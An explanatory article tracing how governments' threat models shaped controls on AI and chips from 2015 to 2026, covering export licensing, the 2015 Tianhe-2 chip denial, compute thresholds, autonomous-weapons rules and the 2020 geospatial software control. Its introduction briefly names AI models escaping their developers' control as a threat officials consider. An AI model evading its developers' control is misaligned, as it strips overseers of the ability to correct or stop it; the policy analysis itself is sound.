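# How the threat a government has in mind shapes its controls on AI, 2015–2026

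## What a threat model is and how governments control technology

Government controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are the legal tools that states use to limit who may buy, build, use or release AI systems and the chips that run them. They include export licences, bans, duties to report to an agency and tests before a model's release. Officials who write such a control need some idea of who might do harm with the technology, and how, because a control written for one danger may do little about another. The danger they had in mind changed several times between 2015 and December 2026. In 2015 officials in Washington were concerned about supercomputers that could simulate nuclear explosions. Later they turned to weapons that recognise targets, then to surveillance, and most recently to general-purpose models that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or escape their developers'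 control. The European Union and several US states also wrote their own rules during this period.

### Threat models

In computer security, a threat model is an account of who might do harm and how. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines it as the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has: what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how much of the system they control. Designers use it to identify the threats that concern them and to put others explicitly out of scope. On the internet, for example, they usually assume that the attacker controls nearly all of the channel between two computers and can read, delete or forge messages. They also assume that nobody has broken into the computers at either end, because a machine the attacker already controls is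 extraordinarily hard to defend.

A defence can work as designed and still fail against a threat its designers left out. *SSL and TLS*, Rescorla's 2001 textbook on secure connections, gives the example of someone who keeps confidential papers in an unbreakable safe while a spy has a video camera in the office. The spy reads the papers whenever the owner takes them out. Rescorla argues against trying to guard against everything, because that leads to deadlock and to protection that costs more than it is worth. But designers need an accurate estimate of the attacker, and that estimate can go out of date. When an attack that experts had thought impractical turns out to be simple, systems stay exposed until people revise their assumptions and rebuild them.

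Engineers normally start from a product. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, has a team ask what it is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether it did a good job. A government is in a different position. It rarely owns the technology that worries it, and it acts through law on companies that may have no wish to harm anyone. In its glossary entry *threat modeling*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes the defence as well as the attack, and for a government the defence comes down to what the law can get hold of. A threat model for public policy is therefore an answer to four questions:

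- Who is the attacker? It might be a foreign army, a company that supplies a police force, an amateur with a grudge, or an AI system that its developer no longer controls.
- What do they need? Possible answers include chips, data, skilled people and access to a finished model.
- Where can a government reach it? The most useful place is a chokepoint: something an attacker needs that few suppliers provide and a government can reach.
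- What can officials count? Nobody can measure danger directly at a customs post, so rules rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for a danger that is not.

AI chips are unusually easy for a government to reach and count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A supplier can withhold a physical chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is easy to measure. And a small number of firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits. A government still has to judge who the attacker is and whether that attacker needs so much computing power.

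Officials can also write a rule around a threat model that they never state. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that this happened in US policy on AI. The White House warned about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Commerce Department's rules counted computing power, and "weaponization", they write, was "often implied rather than specified". A rule that restricts only the fastest chips makes sense if attackers need them, even if officials never state that assumption. Gupta and Reddie cite the Ukrainian army as a counterexample, because it runs small models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. This is good evidence that a rule about computing power misses some weapons, but it doesn't show how well such a rule fits harms that only very large models make possible.

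### The theory inside a control

Public policy scholars reached a similar idea without starting from attackers. Lascoumes and Le Galès (2007), in *Introduction: Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments*, argue that every policy instrument is "a condensed form of knowledge about social control". They reject the view that taxes, licences and statistics are neutral tools from which a government picks whichever works best. They also call policy instruments "the concretization of a theory", a phrase the philosopher Gaston Bachelard used of technical instruments. When a state makes people ask permission before an activity, or declare it afterwards, it marks the activity as risky and generally gives some agency new powers over it.

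They add that instruments have effects of their own, whatever the lawmakers wanted. One effect is inertia, and another is that an instrument fixes how people describe the problem. Their example is the measurement of insecurity through recorded delinquency. Over about 20 years, controversies over those figures led police, courts and politicians to an explanation that linked young people, violence and immigrant neighbourhoods, which these groups then found extremely difficult to abandon.

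Applied to technology, the argument means that a control can reveal a threat model that its preamble leaves out. An export licence fits the theory that the danger travels inside an object and that a border is a good place to stop it. A reporting duty fits the theory that the developer knows something about the danger that the state does not. Lascoumes and Le Galès propose this way of looking at policy in an article that introduces other people's case studies, and they do not test it. They also expect powerful groups to back the instruments that suit them, and it is disputed whether the threat drives the choice of control.

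### Kinds of control

An item control is a licence requirement that depends on what the product is. To write one, officials must know in advance which technical features make a product dangerous and define those features so that an exporter can look them up or measure them. They need to know very little about the buyer's plans.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, applies one to chemical and biological weapons. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, an exporter needs a licence for any item under BIS's regulations, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will be used to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons anywhere in the world. The control works only if someone, usually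 the exporter, finds out the buyer's purpose, and a buyer planning a prohibited use has reason to lie about it. BIS expects exporters to watch for warning signs, and it can also notify them that a particular sale needs a licence.

An end-user control depends on who the recipient is. The best-known American example is the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Officials must know the organisations' names and who owns whom, since a company can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule that November. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

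A threshold is a number above which another legal duty or restriction applies. AI policy often uses compute thresholds, which are based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (training compute). Officials must know both the quantity being measured and how closely it tracks the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains why lawmakers like training compute: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the operator of a data centre may be able to confirm it. The report advises against using training compute alone.

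*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among researchers on how well training compute tracks danger. Some want compute thresholds if governments design them well, others reject them as poor proxies, and others accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk. The link between training compute and danger also weakens over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can get more out of a finished model by using more computing power when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, to reach comparable abilities with much less training. Gupta and Reddie object instead that compute thresholds "operationalize a theory of what risk is", one that favours whatever inspectors can check at ports and in data centres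 over intent and use.

A reporting duty requires a company to give the government information but does not by itself block any activity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for instance, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Officials must know which companies to ask and what to ask them, and they need staff who can judge the answers.

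Tests before release require the most knowledge. Officials, or the testers they rely on, must know what a dangerous ability looks like before anyone has used it to do harm. They must also be able to get the model to display it, and someone must decide which result is bad enough to hold back a release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds based on such results promising but points to practical problems with them.

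Rules often combine several of these kinds of control. A BIS rule of November 2026 includes both an end-use control on certain data centres and new licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to five more countries, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How a US export licence works

An exporter first checks whether the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover the product. According to *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, covered products include American goods that are already abroad, foreign goods with more than a minimum share of controlled American content, and foreign goods made directly with certain American software, technology or production equipment. The US government can therefore restrict a sale between two foreign companies.

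Next the exporter classifies the product against the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Classify your item* explains the five-character Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives a broad category, the letter a product group, and the last three digits a specific entry. In 3A090, which covers certain advanced chips, 3 stands for electronics and A for systems, equipment and components. The exporter can ask the manufacturer for the number, work it out, or request a ruling from BIS. The number and the destination country determine whether the sale needs a licence, so the same chip may need one for one country but not for another. A product that the regulations cover but the list does not describe is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

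Even when an item's classification number and destination don't require a licence, the exporter has to check the use and the user, because either can trigger a licence requirement. Tongele and colleagues call these "catch-all" controls in their slides. To put an organisation on the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it acts, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides. Each entry states which items need a licence and which standard officials will use to review applications.

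Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each licence application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. A licence requirement may only slow trade if applications are reviewed case by case, but it comes close to a ban if denial is presumed.

*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, describes how BIS reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each of the three departments recommends approving an application, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go through a dispute process. Officials may check on the foreign buyer before they decide and again after the goods have shipped. GAO found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information, which was spread across several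 classified and unclassified systems. The BIS branch that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, while its workload grew. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank, exporters reported longer reviews and less news of their applications. Companies have an interest in quick approval, but the audit also suggests that officials often decide with less knowledge than the rules assume.

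### Totals and speeds

Two quantities with nearly the same name run through the rules on AI. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Rules about models count a total number of operations, the work that went into training. Rules about chips measure a speed, in operations per second. Distance and speed stand in the same relation, and the time a training run takes connects the two:

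time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

A high-end AI chip of the early 2020s could perform about 10^15 operations per second, so a company with 10,000 of them could perform about 10^19 per second. Reaching the 10^26-operation threshold in Executive Order 14110 would take 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the same job would take about 289 days.

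Now suppose an export rule limits the company to chips a quarter as fast. With 40,000 of them, it can reach the same total in the same 116 days if it can pay for the extra chips and electricity and connect the chips well enough. A limit on chip speed therefore makes a large total more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

### Putting the questions to a control

The four questions can be used to check whether the attacker officials described would need the thing they count, and whether the government can reach it. The check is worth repeating when the threat changes, because what officials can reach and count under a rule is fixed in legal text until someone amends it, while the attacker they worry about can change within a year. If they fear that an amateur will get expert help with a biological weapon from a very large model, the threshold of 10^26 operations at least applies to the companies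 that train such models. But it doesn't cover an army with small target-recognition models on cheap hardware, because those models fall far below the threshold and the army never has to report anything.

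## Supercomputers and nuclear weapons: the US chip denials of 2015

In early 2015 the fastest publicly known computer in the world was Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou in southern China. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, had built it with about 80,000 Intel processors and planned to double its size that year by adding more. The US government stopped the sale of the additional processors because it believed the machine was helping China's nuclear weapons programme.

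### The refused licence and the Entity List

In August 2014, months before the restriction became public, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register for *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015). Fox Business reported in *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* that the new chips would have taken Tianhe-2 from 33 to more than 110 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), but the first figure is a benchmark result and the second is a theoretical peak. The machine's theoretical peak would have risen from about 54 petaflops to the 110 that TOP500 gave in *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban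 on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

On February 18, 2015, BIS put four organisations on the Entity List: NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and boards to produce Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A, and both machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The notice gave no evidence for this belief. In US export law, "nuclear explosive activities" include everything from researching and designing a nuclear device to testing and maintaining it.

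The licence requirement covered everything under BIS's regulations, so it reached well beyond Intel. *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015) reported that it also stopped Nvidia. Officials were to review applications to supply the supercomputing centres case by case. The same notice listed seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani Network, a terrorist organisation, and set a presumption of denial for them. The centres' treatment was milder on paper, but Intel had already been denied a licence.

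### A state with a few very large machines

The attacker in this threat model was China, which had possessed nuclear weapons since 1964, so refusing it some processors could at most slow the improvement of its existing weapons. China carried out its last nuclear test in 1996, and a country that no longer tests has to rely on old data and simulation to judge how an ageing or altered warhead would behave. More computing power lets weapons designers model an explosion in finer detail or run more variants of it. Under this threat model, the designers needed access to one of a handful of very large machines.

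Supercomputers were easy to find because they filled whole buildings and their owners entered them in the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The best processors for them came mostly from a few American companies, so the US government could restrict access to them by controlling exports.

Officials could measure a computer's arithmetic speed but could infer little about its purpose from speed alone. A machine that can simulate a warhead can also forecast the weather, and these centres served civilian scientists as well. BIS therefore restricted exports to the owners by name. It also had a general limit on computer speed, much older than the dispute with Intel, but the limit was of little use here because of the way BIS measured speed.

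### Adjusted Peak Performance

Since 2006 the US limit on computer exports has used a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the formula for a computer with *n* processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. To count as one under the guide, a processor must have, among other things, at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers.

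The weights reflect how much of its theoretical speed a machine reaches on real work. Vector supercomputers reached a larger share of it than machines built from ordinary chips, and they mattered more to American weapons laboratories. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation" of the difference over a range of applications.

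One of the guide's own examples is the Cray XT3, an American supercomputer of the time, in a version with 1,024 processors. Each processor ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completed two operations per cycle:

- R = 2.6 × 10^9 × 2 = 5.2 × 10^9 operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops
- APP of one processor = 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT
- APP of the whole machine = 1,024 × 0.00156 = about 1.6 WT

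The limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT, so selling this machine to China required a licence. But when servers were linked by a standard commercial network, such as Ethernet, exporters counted only the fastest single server. A cluster of servers with four processors each, using the same kind of chip, would therefore have scored 0.00624 WT, however many servers it had.

Tianhe-2's peak of 54 petaflops is about 16,200 WT, some 2,000 times the limit in force when BIS listed its owners. But NUDT had assembled the machine in China from imported processors, which averaged about 0.2 WT each, and linked them with a network of its own design. A limit on the speed of finished computers does little to stop a buyer who can assemble them at home, so officials had to ask where the chips were going and who would own the machine.

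### A limit that followed the market

The speed limit also had trouble keeping up with ordinary computers. Until 2006 BIS measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit for most exports rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS in January 1996, according to testimony before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). For sales to countries such as Russia and China it reached 28,000 in August 2000, as GAO reported, and 190,000 in January 2002. The new unit did not stop the increases:

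| In force from | Licence needed above (WT) |
|---|---|
| April 24, 2006 | 0.75 |
| June 24, 2011 | 1.5 |
| July 2, 2012 | 3.0 |
| August 30, 2014 | 8.0 |
| September 20, 2016 | 12.5 |
| September 25, 2017 | 16 |
| by early 2023 | 29 |
| March 14, 2023 | 70 |

The limit rose about 93-fold in 17 years, doubling roughly every two and a half years. It rose above the level of the Cray in the example in 2012.

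Most of the changes began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS then put them into American law. For example, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) made the change to 12.5 WT. The trade journal WorldECR (2017) reported the next change, to 16 WT.

The reasons BIS published for raising the limit were mostly about products. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), it said that two manufacturers had released processors with eight cores (the units that do the calculating) and that supercomputer makers would soon adopt them. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, the notice for the 2014 increase, again cited chips with more cores. By 2023 large commercial servers were approaching the limit, and banks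 and hospitals wanted them for their databases. BIS wrote in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) that 70 WT would leave room for a few years' growth. BIS did not discuss how much computing a weapons designer needs in any of these explanations.

In the 2006 notice, BIS considered China mainly in terms of the computing capacity it already had. It set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers had reached that capacity and appeared in the TOP500. BIS also considered the Defense and Energy Departments' own use of supercomputers, so the military purpose still played some part in the decision.

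Congress had tried to keep the danger from being overlooked. A 1998 law required the president to send it a report justifying each new limit 60 days before the limit took effect for countries such as China. In 2002 GAO called for more thorough analysis in these reports, and in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) it concluded that the justification for the new 0.75 WT limit still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

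If the aim is to keep a particular calculation out of reach, every increase in the limit weakens the control, because a simulation that was useful to weapons designers in 2006 is just as useful in 2023. But increases are defensible if officials only wanted to stay ahead, which may have been their aim. The Federal Register (2011) notice of that year's increase gives the purpose as keeping control of "leading edge computers, while decontrolling older computers". Cost also mattered. A study that GAO cited in the 1990s had concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective, and would damage the credibility of export controls in general.

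Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, wrote in the Washington Post in 2015 that his agency had wanted to keep its lead in computing speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). But he came to think that strict export limits were hurting the American computer industry, on which the agency depended. He still favoured limits on exports to countries such as Cuba and North Korea. The Register quoted his argument in its report on the Intel case.

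In August 2014 BIS loosened the general limit, raising it from 3.0 to 8.0 WT, while the Commerce Department tightened control over particular Chinese projects by telling Intel that it could not supply them without a licence. These changes were consistent if officials had stopped worrying about fast computers in general and started worrying about a few owners. The limit still applied to finished machines, but it had become secondary in dealing with the nuclear threat.

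### China's own processors

Some observers expected the refusal to backfire. The Register predicted that Beijing would invest more in its own processor industry, and thought a shell company could buy Xeons on the open market in the meantime. Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) also predicted that the refusal would boost Chinese chip development.

In June 2016, sixteen months after the listings, a new Chinese machine took first place in the TOP500. Sunway TaihuLight, at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, ran at 93 petaflops on the ranking's benchmark, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, the computer Washington had refused to help China enlarge. All of its 40,960 processors were designed in China.

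The refusal probably did not create TaihuLight. A new high-end processor and a machine built around it normally take years to develop, and Intel received its notice from the Commerce Department only 22 months before TaihuLight appeared. By 2011, a supercomputer in Jinan, Sunway BlueLight, was already running on processors from the same Chinese family. The refusal may have brought more money and urgency to this work, and it gave Chinese buyers a good reason to prefer domestic chips. It is hard to say how much difference that made, because nobody can observe what China would have built if Intel's chips had still been available.

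TaihuLight shows that the refusal failed to keep China from owning the world's fastest computer, but the refusal may still have slowed work on nuclear weapons. The upgrade of Tianhe-2, planned for 2015, appeared in the TOP500 only in 2018, after NUDT had replaced the Xeon Phi chips with accelerators of its own. The refusal therefore probably delayed that machine's users by about three years. They could not easily move their work to TaihuLight, because programs written for Intel processors need extensive rewriting for its very different chip. TaihuLight was also less impressive on calculations that constantly fetch data from memory, as many physical simulations do. In 2016 it was slower than the old Tianhe-2 on HPCG, a benchmark designed to reflect such work. There is no public record of how many weapons simulations China ran on any of these machines, so the refusal's effect on the threat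 that officials had named remains unknown.

### What later AI controls took over

BIS kept adding names after 2015. It had published that year's listings without advance notice, partly because a warning would have given the organisations time to stock up or set up aliases. By June 2019, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), NUDT had nevertheless bought goods under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. BIS now described a broader threat, in which American parts powered machines for nuclear and other military simulation. It added more Chinese supercomputer developers, including Sugon, which had publicly acknowledged military customers. In 2021, five years after TaihuLight topped the ranking, BIS listed seven more organisations, including the centre in Wuxi and several chip designers. A list of names works quickly against a known site, but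 BIS has to extend it each time a new site or supplier appears.

Rules on AI chips are also based on operations per second, but they count different operations. APP covers only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, so a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero. BIS chose this rule in 2006 because the old MTOPS measure also counted arithmetic on shorter numbers, which overstated the value of cheap chips for science by up to a factor of two. Developers of AI models do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip can therefore be excellent for AI and have a low APP, so officials who wanted to control such chips needed another formula.

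The Intel case also set a pattern for refusing exports of ordinary commercial chips because of what a very large machine might compute with them. A single Xeon had no special value for weapons design, but officials saw a danger in a particular owner putting tens of thousands of them in one building. In October 2022, when BIS wrote its first broad controls on AI chips, it also extended the restrictions on NUDT and the three centres to many chips made outside the United States.

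## Weapons that recognise targets: rules on use and the 2020 software control

In July 2015, five months after BIS put the Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter warning about weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. Such a weapon can recognise a truck or a person with a camera, a small chip and some software, whereas simulating a warhead takes one of the largest computers in the world. Governments have responded with rules on how armed forces may use these weapons, and the United States also tried controlling exports of one kind of image-analysis software.

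### The open letter of 2015

The researchers presented their letter on July 28, 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 researchers had signed it by then, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies extreme risks. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The count later passed 34,000, according to *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on the site of the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the letter.

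The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Their example, reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. They thought such weapons would be feasible within years.

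The signatories argued for acting early on the grounds that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials" (*Open letter*, as published by The Conversation). Every significant military power could therefore mass-produce them cheaply, and the signatories expected them then to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and suppliers can refuse to sell. If autonomous weapons need no comparable material, governments cannot control them this way. The signatories therefore asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Such a ban relies on states to restrain themselves, as most have done with chemical and biological weapons. It could also indirectly limit terrorists' access, because fewer weapons could leak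 if large armies never mass-produced them.

The claim about raw materials doesn't quite prove that there is no chokepoint, because a drone also needs a processor and few companies make advanced ones. The conclusion holds only if an ordinary processor is good enough, which was a reasonable guess in 2015 and is now much easier to check.

### The Pentagon's rules for its own weapons

The US Department of Defense already had a policy on these weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When the department released the revision, it explained that developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software, and that the weapon must have performed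 reliably under realistic conditions.

The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* relates them to academic terms. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen (a human is "in the loop"). An operator-supervised weapon can choose targets itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human is "on the loop"). An autonomous weapon needs no further human action once switched on. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets, once before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a ship from a salvo of missiles too fast for a person to handle one at a time.

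The threat in this directive is an accident in which the Pentagon's own weapons hit the wrong people. The directive's stated purpose is to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning unintended attacks, less likely and less harmful. The Pentagon needed no chokepoint in the market because it decides what its own forces buy and use, but the directive has no effect on other countries' armies.

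It also permits a great deal. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to an unarmed drone that spots targets for artillery, even if that drone uses the same recognition software as an armed one.

A department can rewrite its own directive much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update the directive. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, which fell in early September. The memorandum was concerned with slow deployment rather than malfunction, the directive's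 original concern. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks to American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment.

Senators were trying to make the human-judgment requirement harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee put it into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished marking up on June 10 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also make the Pentagon tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. But it doesn't explain what human judgment would look like (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive has required "appropriate" human judgment since 2012, and that word leaves most of the decision to the people who apply it.

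### The talks in Geneva

The 2015 signatories wanted a rule for all countries. Diplomats had begun discussing one in Geneva the year before, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. According to a Reuters report in bdnews24 (2026), diplomats are discussing whether to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the existing laws of war and regulate the others.

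In 2023 the member states told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They left open what kind of instrument it would be. The group's mandate ran until 2026, when the Seventh Review Conference was due to decide what to do next.

Treaty supporters Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama arrived with a proposal for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair one of the conference's committees then proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported both proposals and noted that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October.

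The conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to the Reuters account in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

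The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, since "elaborating" an instrument is more than listing its elements, but it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty.

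Some observers now want to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those countries would not bind several of the armies most likely to build them, though it might still make the weapons less acceptable.

Any treaty would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same cameras, chips and motors as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Inspectors can count missiles or drones from outside, but they cannot see whether a human approved an attack. A rule on use directly addresses the danger because it governs the decision to kill, but other governments can check very little of what it requires.

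### The 2018 notice on emerging technologies

The United States was meanwhile looking for something it could license. The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 told the Commerce Department to find "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security and to put suitable controls on them. On November 19, 2018, BIS asked the public how to identify the emerging ones, and gave 14 broad fields as examples. Under AI and machine learning it listed:

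- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error
- computer vision, such as object recognition
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing, such as machine translation
- planning, including scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes
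- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

The notice restricted nothing by itself. Its list covered nearly the whole field of AI, so requiring a licence for everything on it would have restricted phone assistants and translation apps along with weapons. The list named methods and products but did not describe an attacker, and BIS still had to decide which items would help someone do harm. Companies and universities urged it to keep any controls narrow. The law also gave BIS a reason for caution by requiring it to consider whether other countries were developing the same technology and whether a control would hurt American research.

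### Four conditions for one kind of software

BIS's first control on AI software took effect on January 6, 2020, and covered only a small part of one item on that list, computer vision. It applied only to software for training a deep convolutional neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery (pictures of the earth's surface tied to a location) and point clouds (sets of measured points that describe the shape of terrain and buildings). This common type of network learns to recognise small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones.

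BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) put this software in a new entry, 0D521. The D stands for software, and 521 marks a holding category that BIS created in 2012 for items it wants to control before they have a permanent entry. The control covered only software that met four conditions and was "specially designed" for training a model to analyse such imagery, for example to find missile launchers in satellite pictures.

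1. The software has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects in the images. The analyst marks some launchers, and the software extracts these as positive samples, along with negative samples of things that are not launchers.
2. It reduces the variation among the positive samples by normalising their scale, colour and rotation. Seen from above, a launcher can point in any direction, so the software turns the samples the same way and makes their size and colouring similar.
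3. It trains the network on both sets of samples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find launchers in other images, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of objects in the picture.

The entry covered only products that met all four conditions. A developer who marked images in one program and trained the network in another, by typing commands, might have had no single product with the interface in the first condition. The second condition was narrower still, because it required software that reduces variation. Many developers instead deal with rotation by showing the network the same object at many different angles until it learns to ignore the angle. This adds variation, so a training program of this common type did not meet the description.

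The control also did not cover satellite images, collections of labelled samples or a trained network sold without the training tools. The export regulations did not apply to openly published software. Sales to Canada needed no licence, nor did certain shipments for the US government. All other exports needed a licence, including those to Britain and Japan as well as China, and officials were to review applications case by case.

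BIS did not say in the notice who might misuse the software. It gave only the general ground for using the holding category, that an item may provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States" or that foreign policy justifies a control. The most likely worry is that another country's analysts could use the software to search satellite images for American forces much faster. The conditions suggest that BIS had in mind analysts who were short of programmers, because a graphical interface lets someone who knows missile launchers but not machine learning train a detector.

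The 2020 control may have kept a few convenient commercial products from foreign buyers, but it is unlikely to have stopped a capable state from training its own object detector. Free tools for training detectors had been available for years. In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had released xView, a public collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, to encourage research.

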